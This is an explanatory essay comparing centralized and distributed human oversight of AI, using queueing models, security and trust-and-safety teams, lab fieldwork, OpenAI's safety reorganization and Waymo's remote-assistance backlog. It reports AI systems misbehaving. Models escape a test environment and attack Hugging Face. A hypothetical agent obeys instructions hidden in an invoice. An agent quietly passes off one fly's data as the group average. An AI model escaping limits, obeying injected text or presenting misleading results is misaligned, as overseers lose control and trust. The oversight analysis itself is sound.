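# Centralized and distributed human oversight of AI: the risks of relying on a small specialist team

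## What AI oversight consists of and who can carry it out

Human oversight of AI is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan and an engineer who watches a company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and can switch them off. Every company or public body that uses an AI system, including a laboratory that uses its own models, has to decide who does this work. It can choose centralized oversight, in which one specialist team monitors AI across the whole organization and decides how to respond, or distributed oversight, in which departments, users or several separate teams share those tasks.

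Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a longer definition with the same core in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They use "deliberate" to mean that somebody has assigned the overseers to the role, trained them and given them a place in the organization. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting a process, flagging a case or having the whole system retrained. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a reviewer who approves everything provides no effective oversight.

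The European Union's AI Act gives organizations that deploy high-risk systems a lot of room in choosing overseers. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarizes the Act's oversight duties in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' record of a 2025 research seminar. The deploying organization must pick people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. They can be employees who already use the system in their work, or outsiders. Private users have no such duty, but they often find problems. At the same seminar, Motahhare Eslami described "everyday oversight", in which ordinary users investigate and publicize harms that formal audits miss.

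Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define oversight more narrowly. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. The distinction matters in practice because a team may be able to read every log but have no way to stop the system. In their account, oversight that aims to prevent harm always needs some form of control as well. The broad definition covers both, but it is worth checking whether a given team has both.

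### Four jobs

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds, and the agent starts paying people who never bought anything. A clerk notices the odd payments and tells a supervisor, who has more authority. The supervisor decides to stop refunds until someone finds the cause, and an engineer cuts off the agent's access to the payment system. These three people have done four different jobs: noticing a problem, escalating it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the intervention.

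Gaube and colleagues describe the process slightly differently, as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then return to monitoring. They count escalation as one kind of intervention, in which one group of overseers flags a problem for another. It deserves separate treatment here because it hands the problem to someone else. If the supervisor never reads the clerk's message, the other two jobs don't happen.

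The jobs also have different requirements. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and co-authors. An effective overseer has the power to change what happens, knows enough to recognize a risk, is fit to work (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and wants to do the job properly. The refund clerk had the knowledge but lacked the power, while the engineer had the power but might have watched those payments go by for a month without seeing anything wrong. Faas and colleagues accept that an overseer may delegate the intervention to someone else, and they expect overseers to be either subject experts or people specially trained to spot AI failures. When an organization splits the work this way, the handovers have to make up for what each person lacks.

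Each of the four jobs can be centralized or distributed independently of the others, which gives sixteen combinations. In only two of these are all four jobs arranged the same way. One company might call its oversight centralized because a central team makes the decisions, although clerks notice the problems and every department keeps its own off switch. Another might call its oversight centralized because a central team does all the monitoring, although department heads make every decision. These safeguards are very different and have different weak points, but both could appear as "centralized" on an organization chart.

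### Layers of oversight in a hospital

The jobs also repeat on different timescales. Gaube and colleagues begin by distinguishing two layers. The task layer is where the work is done, and it includes the AI system, the people who use it, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer includes the people who monitor that work and intervene, along with their software and rules. Both layers consist of roles, so the same person can have a role in each.

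Gaube and colleagues use the reading of head CT scans as their medical example. An AI tool highlights suspect regions, estimates the probability of haemorrhage (bleeding) and can move urgent scans up the queue. A radiologist reads the images and signs the report. They apply three kinds of oversight to this task: real-time, systemic and compliance.

| Oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
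|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists who report on the scans | The tool's output on each scan, against their own reading | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, alert the emergency teams |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Patterns across many cases, such as clusters of errors or a slow decline in accuracy | Restrict or suspend the tool, change local procedures, require retraining |
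| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

An example illustrates the table. The tool misses a small bleed in a patient who has recently had surgery. The radiologist sees it on the image, overrides the tool, writes the correct report and logs the discrepancy. This protects the patient but does not fix the tool, and a colleague on the night shift may encounter the same fault with less time to look. A clinical safety officer who reads many radiologists' logs can see that the misses cluster in patients after surgery. The department's governance committee can then limit the tool to other patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the fault to the vendor. If the fault breaches the tool's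 approval, a regulator can intervene.

Oversight of single scans at this hospital is distributed among the radiologists, who each notice problems, decide what to do and intervene at their own desks. Sending every scan to a committee would be impractical. Decisions about the tool as a whole are much more centralized, since no radiologist sees enough cases to detect a slow decline in its performance. Even the safety officer's role is duplicated. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), NHS England's standards for health software require one Clinical Safety Officer, a senior registered clinician, at the manufacturer and another at the organization that deploys the product.

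The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients. It grew out of discussions at the 2025 seminar, and Gaube and colleagues tried it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the CT scans. This exposed design problems, such as the risk in the hiring case that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The insulin case stretches the idea of an overseer, because the person who watches in real time is the pump's user, who can override a dose or turn the automation off. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, which is a limitation because companies are moving toward such systems.

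### Three kinds of team that already do similar work

Companies already employ people to watch for problems all day, and how they organize those people is the closest thing to a track record for AI oversight.

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to alerts. Its analysts usually work in tiers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes Tier 1 analysts, often junior, who sort incoming alerts and escalate the serious ones to Tier 2 for investigation. The most experienced analysts, in Tier 3, handle major incidents and hunt for attackers who have set off no alarm. In principle a separate team handles the response, but *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that most organizations combine the two. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American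 non-profit research organization MITRE, describes models ranging from security as an extra duty for staff with other jobs, through a distributed SOC with members in various parts of the organization, to a centralized SOC under one authority. There are also federated SOCs, which share a parent organization but mostly run themselves.

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 security professionals and found that a single, centralized security operations center (SOC) was the most common arrangement, at 33%. But 77% said that user reports trigger a response. Organizations also often hire an outside firm to sort alerts first and escalate some to their own staff. So a SOC that looks centralized may rely on people outside it to notice many of the problems.

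The SOC has a large weakness as a model for AI oversight because it mostly looks for hostile outsiders. An intruder has no legitimate access to the network, so removing them is always right. An AI agent, however, does have legitimate access, its mistakes can look like ordinary work, and stopping it also stops work that a department wants done. An analyst therefore needs to understand the agent's work, for example knowing enough about refunds to tell a bad one from a good one.

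Trust-and-safety teams, the staff of an online service who write and enforce rules against abuse, come closer to that sort of judgment. *Key Functions and Roles*, from the field's professional association, TSPA, divides the work among policy staff who write the rules, operations staff who run day-to-day moderation, engineers who build detection tools, and others who investigate networks of abusers or answer requests from the police. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* explains that outside vendors often review most of the content while employees take the high-risk cases, and that volunteers do much of the moderating on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* distinguishes a centralized model, in which one team handles everything from writing the rules to enforcing them, from a dispersed model, in which specialists work within the business units and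 report to the head of each unit. Most large technology companies have centralized, although *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) stresses that the structure varies widely between companies.

A company can have an oversight team but give it little power to act. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 trust-and-safety professionals, and a recurring complaint was that they had responsibility but limited autonomy. Of the four jobs, they seem to do the noticing and escalating while somebody else decides. The comparison with AI oversight has another weakness, because trust-and-safety staff deal mainly with people who misuse a service and apply written rules to what those people post or do. An overseer of AI agents checks the company's own tool, often on tasks for which nobody has yet written a rule.

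AI laboratories have no standard structure for their safety staff, but a large one typically has researchers who work on making models behave as intended, testers who probe a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and a safeguards team that watches for misuse by customers. More senior people tend to make the big decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. Most of this is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and much of it happens before anyone outside the laboratory has used the model. Laboratory staff can also retrain a model when they find a problem, whereas a hospital or bank that buys access to it can usually only restrict it or switch it off. A laboratory's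 position is much closer to theirs when it uses its own agents to work on its own code, because it is then a deploying organization with the same problem as any other.

### One company, two arrangements

In a hypothetical company, ten departments, including purchasing, payroll and customer service, use AI agents. Software raises an alert whenever an agent does something unusual. Each department produces 5 alerts an hour, for a total of 50. For each alert, a reviewer checks what the agent did and either lets it pass or intervenes. Each reviewer can clear 6 alerts an hour, so the company's ten reviewers can clear 60.

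At one extreme, the company puts one reviewer in each department. The purchasing reviewer sees only purchasing's alerts, which take up fifty minutes of every hour, and answers to the head of purchasing. All four jobs stay inside the department. The reviewer can ask a colleague in person whether a strange order was intentional, and can stop the agent without asking anyone outside the department.

At the other extreme, all ten reviewers sit in one central team under a head of oversight. They share a single queue, and whoever is free takes the next alert from any department. The central team makes the decisions, and only it can stop an agent. In this pure form, the staff in purchasing use the agent but have no duty to watch it and no agreed way to report a concern.

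Both arrangements have the same number of reviewers, who can clear the same number of alerts in an hour. Any difference in how well the arrangements work therefore comes from where the reviewers sit, what they know and which of them may act, not from the budget. If the purchasing agent changes the bank details of a long-standing supplier, the local reviewer may know that this supplier has used the same bank for years. The central reviewer has never heard of the supplier, but may have seen an agent in another department make the same kind of change an hour earlier.

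## Why organizations gather oversight in a specialist team

The most measurable advantage of a central team is speed. In the hypothetical company, the ten reviewers can clear 60 alerts an hour and only 50 arrive. With one reviewer in each department, an alert still waits about 50 minutes on average before anyone looks at it, compared with about 3 minutes when all ten work from one queue. An agent that has started paying the wrong supplier can make many more payments during the longer wait.

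### One queue or ten

The difference comes from the random timing of alerts. Purchasing might get no alerts before ten o'clock and then eight in the next half hour, so its reviewer sits idle and then falls behind. The payroll reviewer may be free at that moment but doesn't see purchasing's alerts.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, puts numbers on this. Its simplest standard model, M/M/1, describes a single reviewer (the 1) who takes alerts in order of arrival. The two Ms mean that alerts arrive at random, independently of one another, and that handling times also vary at random around an average. If λ alerts arrive in an average hour and the reviewer can clear μ, then

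average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) hours

For one department, λ is 5 alerts an hour and μ is 6, so the wait is 5 / (6 × 1) hours, or 50 minutes. The check then takes another 10 minutes. The reviewer's spare capacity, μ − λ, is one alert an hour, and waits grow very quickly as it shrinks.

For several reviewers with a shared queue, the usual tool is the Erlang C formula, which grew out of the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges. It gives the probability that a new alert finds every reviewer busy. Let c be the number of reviewers, and let a be the total arrival rate divided by μ, which is also the average number of reviewers at work. Then

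probability of waiting = T / (S + T)

T = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a^2/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it. S is the weight of the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and T is the weight of those in which nobody is. In the company, c is 10 and a is 50/6, or about 8.33. That makes T about 2,670 and S about 2,806, so the probability of waiting is 0.49. Dividing this by the team's spare capacity of 60 − 50 = 10 alerts an hour gives an average wait of 0.049 hours, just under 3 minutes.

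A lone reviewer is busy five-sixths of the time, so 83% of alerts have to wait. Pooling reduces that share to 49%. Most of the gain, however, comes from shortening the remaining waits from an hour to 6 minutes, because all the company's spare capacity now serves one queue. With ten separate queues, there is an 84% chance at any moment that at least one reviewer is idle while alerts wait in another department.

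The same formulas also cover arrangements in between, in which the company forms five pairs or two teams of five.

| Reviewers sharing a queue | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 50 minutes | 65% |
| 2 | 76% | 23 minutes | 46% |
| 5 | 62% | 7 minutes | 18% |
| 10 | 49% | 3 minutes | 4% |

Two teams of five already get most of the benefit of shorter waits, so waiting times are a stronger reason to avoid isolated reviewers than to form a single team. Reviewers don't need to share an office or a boss either. They could stay in their departments and take each other's overflow, as long as they know enough about each other's work.

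That last condition is a weakness of the calculation, which assumes that a central reviewer checks a purchasing alert as quickly as the purchasing reviewer would. If unfamiliarity adds one minute to each ten-minute check, the pool's average wait rises from 3 minutes to more than 9. If it adds a little under two minutes, the average wait is no shorter than it would be with ten people working alone. If each check takes 12 minutes, the team can clear only 50 alerts an hour, as many as arrive, and the queue grows without limit.

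Real alerts also arrive in bursts, since one broken agent can raise dozens in a few minutes. A pool handles a burst from one department much better than a lone reviewer does, but it doesn't have that advantage when a fault hits every department at once. A pool also handles absences better. If the purchasing reviewer is ill, 40 of purchasing's alerts pile up in an eight-hour day, whereas if one of the ten pooled reviewers is ill, the average wait for everybody rises to about 11 minutes.

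### Rare skills

Some alerts require knowledge that few people have. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and the AI purchasing agent reads and obeys them. Someone who has worked in purchasing for twenty years may never think of this explanation for the alert. If the company can afford only two people who would, and places them in purchasing and payroll, the other eight departments have nobody with that knowledge. On a central team, those two people can take unusual cases from any department.

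Security operations centres have faced this shortage for years. MITRE advises them to assume that cybersecurity professionals will be scarce, that they will have to train many of their own, and that staff will keep leaving. Its remedies include career paths, a sense of belonging to a team, and written records of what experienced analysts know. These are hard to provide for a lone reviewer in payroll, who has no fellow reviewers to learn from or teach. When that reviewer resigns, payroll may lose its knowledge of its own AI agents.

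MITRE doesn't recommend a centralized SOC for every organization and treats size as a key factor in the choice. Its examples of organizations with a distributed SOC are small and medium-sized businesses, colleges and local governments. Centralized SOCs appear in medium-sized and larger organizations. For large businesses and government institutions, MITRE describes a coordinating or hierarchical SOC that sits over several others. So the largest organizations are also partly distributed, presumably because one team can't know all of their business.

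The current guide's advice also seems softer than that of its predecessor, a 2014 book by the security engineer Carson Zimmerman. The book's first strategy was to consolidate monitoring, detection, response and the upkeep of defensive tools under one organization, according to Route Fifty's *10 ways to recharge cybersecurity ops centers* (2014). The 2022 guide, which Zimmerman co-wrote, tells readers to build a structure that fits their needs. Zimmerman still favours consolidation. According to a summary of a conference talk, *One SOC, The Whole SOC, and Nothing But The SOC* (2025), Zimmerman believes SOCs fail because organizations split up functions that have to work together, not because they lack tools or talent. These are the judgments of experienced practitioners, and a comparison of how many attacks each arrangement catches would be much stronger evidence.

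### Consistent decisions and faint patterns

Ten reviewers who rarely talk to each other will apply different standards. One may stop an agent whenever it changes a supplier's bank details, while another allows it if the amount is small. Since the departments share suppliers and a payment system, a fraudster only needs to find the most lenient reviewer. The inconsistency is also unfair to staff, who see an agent stopped in one department for something it is allowed to do in another.

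MITRE's answer is to write down categories of incident, the steps for responding to each, and the route for escalation. It wants enough structure to make responses consistent and timely and to reduce the analysts' biases, while leaving them free to follow their intuition. A company can write such rules without a central team. But people rarely apply a written rule in the same way unless they see each other's cases, and members of one team do. (They can also all apply a bad rule in the same way.)

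A central team can also notice patterns too faint for any one department to see. Suppose a company has ten departments, and each department's agent normally makes an average of one unexpected change a week to a supplier's bank details, nearly always for an innocent reason. Then a software update introduces a fault that doubles the rate. The purchasing reviewer now sees two changes instead of one, which isn't alarming, because if the changes occur independently at random, a department will have two or more in about one normal week in four. But the count across the whole company has risen from 10 to 20, and chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 290 weeks, or every five or six years.

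To get this advantage from a shared queue, somebody has to count similar cases across the company. If each central reviewer just takes the next alert, the 20 changes are spread among ten people, and each person sees about two of them, as the department reviewers did. MITRE makes a related recommendation that SOCs bring data from many sources into one set of tools with a consistent view. Software could also do the counting for ten local reviewers, if the departments recorded their alerts in the same form and somebody was responsible for checking the total.

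### Agents in a biology laboratory

Instead of using full-time reviewers, many organizations have whoever is using the agent oversee it on top of their other work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines what this requires. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team of biologists and computer scientists tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks.

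Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have control over how it works, and be able to intervene in time. The ability to intervene depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the products they examined, builders had focused mostly on intervention. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than explaining clearly to users what an agent has done.

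One of the laboratory's tasks shows the knowledge problem. Researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the permitted margin of error. When the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly with a lot of data to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so a user who checked only the answer would have accepted it.

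The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described another error that is even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement. Ryo had simple checks for the graphs, such as whether the left and right legs alternate as they do in a walking fly. But the legs may still alternate after a one-frame shift, so even a knowledgeable person with a good check could miss the error.

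More information doesn't necessarily help people observe what AI systems do. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Anyone who wanted to verify the work would have had to read a 7,230-word log, even though a person might have asked the question to save ten minutes.

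The laboratory team also found control difficult and debated how much of the scientific method to put in an agent's instructions. If the instructions were sparse, the agent had to fill in the method itself and could easily get it wrong, but writing detailed ones required the scientist to do much of the thinking first, which defeats part of the purpose of using an agent.

An organization can nonetheless name a user as the responsible overseer and consider the matter settled. The user may have no right to revoke the agent's passwords, order a rerun or obtain the vendor's records, and no time set aside for review. Giving users responsibility without authority doesn't work as a safeguard, because someone who notices a problem still can't stop it. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The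 organization also believes it has oversight, so it has less reason to pay for any.

A manager could read all this as a case for a central team. A full-time team would have time for the 7,230 words. Its authority could also be set out in one written charter signed by senior executives, as MITRE recommends for a SOC, which is easier than securing the same powers for hundreds of individual users. But a central team can also lack authority. Trust-and-safety staff complained of this when Shulruff and Menking interviewed them.

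Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organizations that deploy them to share responsibility, with usable controls for individuals, review and escalation within teams, and audits across the organization. They don't recommend a central team, and their evidence suggests why one might struggle. The fly error came to light because someone knew that this laboratory averages each fly's data first. A reviewer who didn't know that would have seen a neat file of acceptable numbers.

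Unlike ordinary users, though, Ryo's team had the job of testing agents on tasks with known answers, which gave them a reason to keep investigating after the answer came out right. A biologist with a paper deadline has much less reason to do so. The fieldwork therefore supports giving oversight to people with time, authority and knowledge of the subject, but it is hard to tell from one laboratory which part of an organization they should sit in.

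Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, also provide some evidence about how oversight feels as an extra duty. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and its 159 student users, and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive, had little contact with one another over it, and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer deliberately held back the feedback to check its quality, and used it to update the assistant only once.

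Faas and colleagues then changed the software. Letting tutors filter which conversations they read made the work more interesting, and letting them share cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community they valued. They still had doubts about whether the work mattered. The study had only eight participants and no full-time team for comparison. A full-time team could probably fix the isolation, and could insist on hearing what happened to its reports, but reading such conversations all day might well be more tedious than reading five a week.

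### More guards, less security

When individual users miss things, asking more people to watch may not help. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned of a similar problem in nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards on its nuclear facilities, and Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

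Engineers often add spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails. Unlike spare parts, guards know about each other, and each may relax, assuming that another is paying attention. Sagan called this social shirking. He also pointed out that managers who feel well protected may take more risks, and that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor.

Shirking is a form of diffusion of responsibility. In Latané and Darley's classic 1968 experiment, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. According to The Decision Lab's *Diffusion of Responsibility*, 85% of those who thought they were alone went to help, against 31% of those who thought others were listening. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, connects shirking with a related effect, in which people who aren't sure whether something is wrong look at everyone else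 and conclude that all is well if nobody seems worried. This applies to ambiguous events such as an odd-looking refund.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) suspects that the error survived partly because so many people were checking. But the reviewers may simply have had no good way to see the switches.

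The damage from shirking depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Sagan illustrated it with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and every extra guard lowers the effectiveness of each by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) criticized the model in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, and tried a version in which every extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The table shows the chance that the group succeeds, assuming the guards act independently and one success is enough.

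| Guards | Sagan: each guard's effectiveness | Sagan: the group's | Bunn: each guard's effectiveness | Bunn: the group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, a second guard helps, a third slightly reduces the group's effectiveness, and six guards are no better than none. In Bunn's, extra guards soon stop helping but do little harm. Bunn thinks his pattern is more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that everyone has stopped paying attention. With a reduction of only 5% per guard, the group's effectiveness rises quickly to nearly 100% and stays there.

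Bunn also considered the possibility that guards perform better when they have colleagues. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay. If a lone guard is only 10% effective but each new colleague makes every guard a fifth more effective, nine guards together are almost certain to succeed. No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks, but noted that guards know when they are being tested and are least likely to shirk then.

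Later modelling gave mixed results. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, the policy backfired because of infiltration by traitors, though shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration more damaging. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, shows that free riding alone can make a larger team less reliable, depending on how much trouble each member saves by relaxing. It is therefore reasonable to expect some loss of effort when more people watch the same thing, but a complete collapse seems unlikely.

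In AI oversight, responsibility becomes diffuse mainly when several people are asked to watch the same thing. One reviewer per department creates little diffusion, because everyone knows whose job it is to handle purchasing's alerts. The danger is greater when a company tells users, department heads, IT staff and the vendor all to watch an agent but gives none of them the final duty to act. A central team has a clear advantage in this case, since staff know where to send a concern and managers know who should have dealt with it. But ten people with a shared queue can also shirk, by leaving long, tedious alerts for the next colleague. The software should assign each alert to one named person and make it hard to hand back.

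Bunn also worried that guard forces that expanded in a hurry would lower their hiring standards and cut training, or make existing guards work longer hours. He cited some evidence that all of this was happening at American plants after 2001. A company that appoints an AI overseer in every department within a month runs similar risks.

Norman points out that when a security measure gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. A reviewer in purchasing knows that the orders have to go out by the end of the month, and may let an agent's odd behaviour pass out of loyalty to colleagues. A central reviewer feels less of that pressure.

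### OpenAI's Preparedness team

A reorganization at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what an organization might lose by dividing up a specialist team, though there are two accounts of what happened. The Preparedness team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

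OpenAI disputed this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web added this reply to Constantin's article on August 18. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that OpenAI presents the change as a way to build safety more deeply into the development of its models.

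In both accounts, different senior people are in charge of different subjects. The accounts differ over whether these people and their staff are still a team. Constantin's original article, which came before OpenAI's reply, concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI's reply in effect says that one person does, at least on the organization chart.

A shared manager isn't the same as a shared team, especially for problems that fall between subjects. Weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was plainly a cybersecurity matter, but the escape also raised the question of whether models stay within the limits people set for them, which doesn't clearly belong to cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement. People in a single team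 would have to argue about who should deal with that question, while separate owners could each reasonably treat it as mostly someone else's.

Combinations of abilities pose a similar difficulty. A model might fall just short of a worrying level in both hacking and automating AI research, so each leader could truthfully report that it is below the threshold. But the two abilities together might be more dangerous than either alone, since the model could hack into systems to obtain computing power for AI research. Someone has to read both sets of results in detail, not just the verdicts, to notice this.

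Jain could do this, but a head of safety has less time for each subject than the person who leads it, and depends on what those leaders choose to pass on. One person's overview is also easy to lose. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI's safety leadership, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. He left as the company merged safety with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). When a team works through cases together, several people remember why it made a decision.

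Dividing the work by subject also has advantages. A biologist who works beside the people training a model may hear about a new ability sooner, and get the model changed more easily, than a member of a separate team who arrives shortly before release. OpenAI could keep these advantages and still have a group that examines the results from all subjects together. The company's Safety Advisory Group could do much of this if its members see the detailed findings on every subject and have time to discuss them before the company decides on a release.

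## How one team becomes a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a person, team, tool or decision whose failure disables a whole safeguard. A central oversight team can become one in three ways. It may receive more work than it can handle. It may rely on a few people for some skill or power, and stop functioning properly when they are away. Or the response to every warning may depend on one decision, which somebody gets wrong. A company that confuses these problems will choose the wrong remedy. For example, adding reviewers will shorten a queue but won't correct a bad final decision.

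### A surge in one department

Suppose a faulty update makes the hypothetical company's purchasing agent misbehave, and purchasing's alerts rise from 5 to 20 an hour. The ten departments now produce 65 alerts an hour. The pooled reviewers can clear 60, so their backlog grows by 5 every hour and payroll's alerts wait behind purchasing's. With one reviewer in each department, the purchasing reviewer falls behind by 14 alerts an hour, but the other nine departments are unaffected.

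Separate reviewers therefore contain the problem but leave purchasing much worse off. The table shows the situation after eight hours. It includes a third arrangement, in which the pooled reviewers handle purchasing's alerts only when no other department has one waiting.

| Arrangement | Backlog from the surge | Wait for a new purchasing alert | Wait for a new alert elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per department | 112 | 18 hours 40 minutes | 50 minutes, as usual |
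| Shared queue, in order of arrival | 40 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Shared queue, purchasing last | 40 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 4 minutes |

The backlog figures are calculated by subtraction, which leaves out random bunching that would make the backlogs somewhat longer. The usual waits are calculated with the queueing formulas used to show the advantage of pooling.

In the ordinary shared queue, the other nine departments wait 40 minutes instead of their usual 3. That is still less than the 50 minutes they would always wait with separate reviewers, and the surge must last about a full working day before the pool becomes worse for them. In a larger surge, with three departments each producing 20 alerts an hour, the pool receives 95 an hour and everyone's wait exceeds 50 minutes within an hour and a half.

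Reviewing purchasing's alerts last protects everyone else, but those alerts may be the most urgent because purchasing is where the agent is malfunctioning. Stopping the agent would usually be better because it ends the surge. But somebody first has to notice that the extra alerts share a cause, and reviewers who each take the next alert from the queue may not.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

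On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of cars in the area. The cars drive themselves but can ask remote staff for advice in ambiguous situations. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a person to confirm that they should go, then wait for the answer.

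According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the cars coped well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo adds that many things can cause such a stop, including heavy traffic, so the dark traffic lights don't account for all of them.

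Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published the same week, explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but the company now had to adapt them to its current size.

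The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, summarized a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo also took almost an hour to respond to city staff in one case. (SFCTA writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.)

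Waymo told a US senator in a letter that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any given time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same number and a fleet of 3,000 cars, which works out at one person for every 43 cars. Both documents date from February 17, 2026, two months after the power cut. Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at the March hearing, so it isn't clear how many people were on duty on the evening of the power cut.

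These figures don't fully explain the backlog. Waymo says an average request gets an answer within seconds. If 70 people had been on duty and all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, each would have given only 100 answers over the whole day. Perhaps the requests came very close together, or took much longer than usual in the chaos. Perhaps few staff could handle them, since Waymo sends each request only to someone with the right certification, and the same staff also serve other cities. Outsiders can't check these explanations. Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

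Whatever the exact cause, pooling offers little protection against this kind of surge, because hundreds of cars had the same problem on the same evening. According to a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult in a system that treats each car separately.

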